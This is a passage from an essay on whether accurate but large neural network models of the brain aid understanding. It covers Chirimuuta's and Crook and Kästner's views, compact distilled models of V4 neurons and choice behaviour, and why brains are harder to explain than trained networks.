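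Chirimuuta applies de Regt's test of intelligibility, which the arrows pass and the recurrent network fails. In the published version of her paper, she adds that writing out the network's equations wouldn't help, because they have too many terms. Like Elgin, she concludes that understanding often comes from simplified models that aren't literally true. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) notes that de Regt designed his test for physics, where a few fundamental theories support many models. Neuroscience has many models but no such theory, so the paper proposes a broader notion of intelligibility.

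Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that neuroscientists have to choose. They agree that simple models are easier to understand, but neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a person can learn more about it from a model that she only partly understands. In their example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, which he can do perfectly. Alice's model includes all five with the right multipliers, but she forgets one factor and makes slips in the arithmetic. Suppose every factor is 10 and the multipliers are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the right answer is 27. Bob predicts 20. Alice leaves out the last factor and mistakes 0.8 for 0.7, so she predicts 25.

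Alice predicts better than Bob, but the example doesn't settle the dispute, because Chirimuuta argues that someone can predict better without understanding more. Bob's model leaves out the third factor, and Alice does understand more if she can also say what will happen when that factor changes. But she can do this because her model has only five terms. If it had five million, she might get a good prediction from a computer and have no idea which factor mattered.

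Crook and Kästner therefore need a way to get information out of large networks. They recommend training a network on a task that matters to the animal, comparing its behaviour with the animal's, analysing the network's parts, and using the results to suggest experiments on the brain. Konstantin Willeke and colleagues had begun similar work in 2023. They made pictures to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible in V4, a middle stage of a monkey's ventral visual stream. Some showed shapes like eyes, others fur, grids or curves, and many looked strikingly like the pictures that excite single neurons in InceptionV1. The researchers suggested using InceptionV1 to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, and testing the predictions in monkeys.

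Researchers can also learn from networks by comparing them. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues wanted to know whether short-lived changes in the connections between neurons help animals keep something in mind for a few seconds. In 2022 they trained recurrent networks with and without such changes. Both kinds could ignore distractions, but those with the changes performed better when connections were lost. Their activity was also more like that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex, an area involved in this kind of memory. The comparison is evidence about what the changes might be for, even though nobody had fully explained either kind of network.

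Crook and Kästner are right that better prediction doesn't have to mean less understanding. In a given case, that depends on whether anyone can get a usable explanation out of the accurate model. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes much the same point about the very large networks that researchers now fit to brain recordings, arguing that these networks are unlikely to transform neuroscience by themselves.

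### Making accurate models small

Chirimuuta's trade-off would be less worrying if the accurate models could be made much shorter without losing accuracy. Several groups have tried this.

In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a large group of networks directly on recordings from V4 neurons in macaques. Together, the networks predicted the neurons' responses about 50% more accurately than the usual models, which rely on image classifiers. The researchers then distilled the group into a separate small network for each neuron, with about 5,000 times fewer weights and about the same accuracy. To test the small networks, they used them to design new pictures, some meant to excite a neuron as much as possible and others meant to change its response with a slight alteration. When the monkeys saw these pictures, the neurons responded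 much as predicted.

The models were small enough for the researchers to see how the computation is organised. They all began with similar filters, which pick out simple features of a picture, and differed mainly in how they combined these features. Cowley and colleagues could follow the steps by which one network detects dots. Nobody could have followed such steps in the large group, where the same computation was spread over millions of weights. The small networks are good evidence that accurate models of these neurons don't have to be enormous, though the monkey's brain may detect dots by different steps.

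Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, modelled choices rather than neurons. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses between two options again and again, and each pays off with some probability that may change. Psychologists usually assume that the animal keeps an estimate V of how good an option is and updates it after each reward r:

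V(new) = V + α · (r − V)

If V is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.2 and the animal gets a reward of 1, V rises to 0.6. The rule is easy to understand, but real animals often depart from it.

Ji-An and colleagues replaced such rules with recurrent networks of only one to four units. Across six tasks, these often predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than the standard rules, and about as well as much larger networks. A network with a single unit stores everything it remembers as one number, so the researchers could graph how each outcome changes that number. The graphs showed, for example, that the learning rate wasn't constant, and that an animal's tendency to repeat its last choice depended on how strongly it already preferred one option. A larger network may have captured the same habits, but nobody could have read them off a graph with a hundred dimensions. The small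 networks describe behaviour, but they don't show what each of the many neurons involved in a monkey's choice does.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) looked for short computer programs that predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies. A language model wrote many candidate programs, a computer scored how well each predicted the recorded choices, and the language model then wrote variations on the best ones. For all three species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best models that scientists had written by hand.

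A person can read these programs line by line. If one line makes the simulated animal gradually forget the option it didn't choose, a researcher can delete that line, see how much worse the predictions become, and design an experiment in which forgetting should matter. This is harder with a network, because no single weight represents forgetting. But the names in the code can be misleading. The language model may call a quantity "value" because psychologists do, which isn't evidence that the fly tracks anything like value.

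All three projects began with accuracy and then looked for something short. Other neuroscientists prefer to start small. *Not playing around*, a neuroscientist's essay in The Transmitter, argues that models with just a few neurons are essential and may be all the field needs. Stafford's *The 1,000 neuron challenge* describes a competition to design model brains of 1,000 neurons that have to find their way through a maze after less than 100 seconds of training. A small model that does a task shows one way a brain could do it, but recordings from an animal are needed to show whether the animal does it that way.

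### What is harder, and easier, about brains

Explanations of brains have to meet the same standards as explanations of trained networks, but they are harder to test, partly because neuroscientists have less access to what they are studying. Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that most recordings covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. Even with a complete wiring diagram, neuroscientists would still need to know how strongly and in what way each connection acts.

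The second is that nobody can run a brain twice from the same starting point. An engineer can copy a network, give both copies the same picture, change one activation in one copy and compare the outputs. A monkey that sees a picture again has already seen it once, may be more tired, and may have learned something in between. Neuroscientists can repeat a trial many times and average the results, but averaging can hide changes that happen during testing.

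Noise is a related problem. If a neuron responds differently to the same picture each time, even a perfect model can't predict every response. When researchers average over n repeats, the largest share of the variation that a model can explain is

S / (S + N/n)

where S is the variation due to the picture and N is the variation due to noise. If S and N are equal, a perfect model explains only 50% of the variation in single responses, but 94% after 16 repeats. So someone who reads that a model explains 45% needs to know whether the limit was 50% or 94%. For an artificial network without built-in randomness, the limit is always 100%, and every error is the explanation's fault.

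Brains, unlike artificial networks, also have an evolutionary history. Evolution produced many types of cell and much of the brain's large-scale structure, often by altering what was already there. This gives researchers more to describe, but it may also help them, because related animals inherit similar structures. A neuroscientist can check whether an account of one monkey's V4 also holds for other monkeys, and she usually has to, since the aim is rarely to understand a single animal. An account that holds for all of them has to describe what they have in common rather than the connections between particular cells, so it is likely to be shorter than a full description of any one brain.
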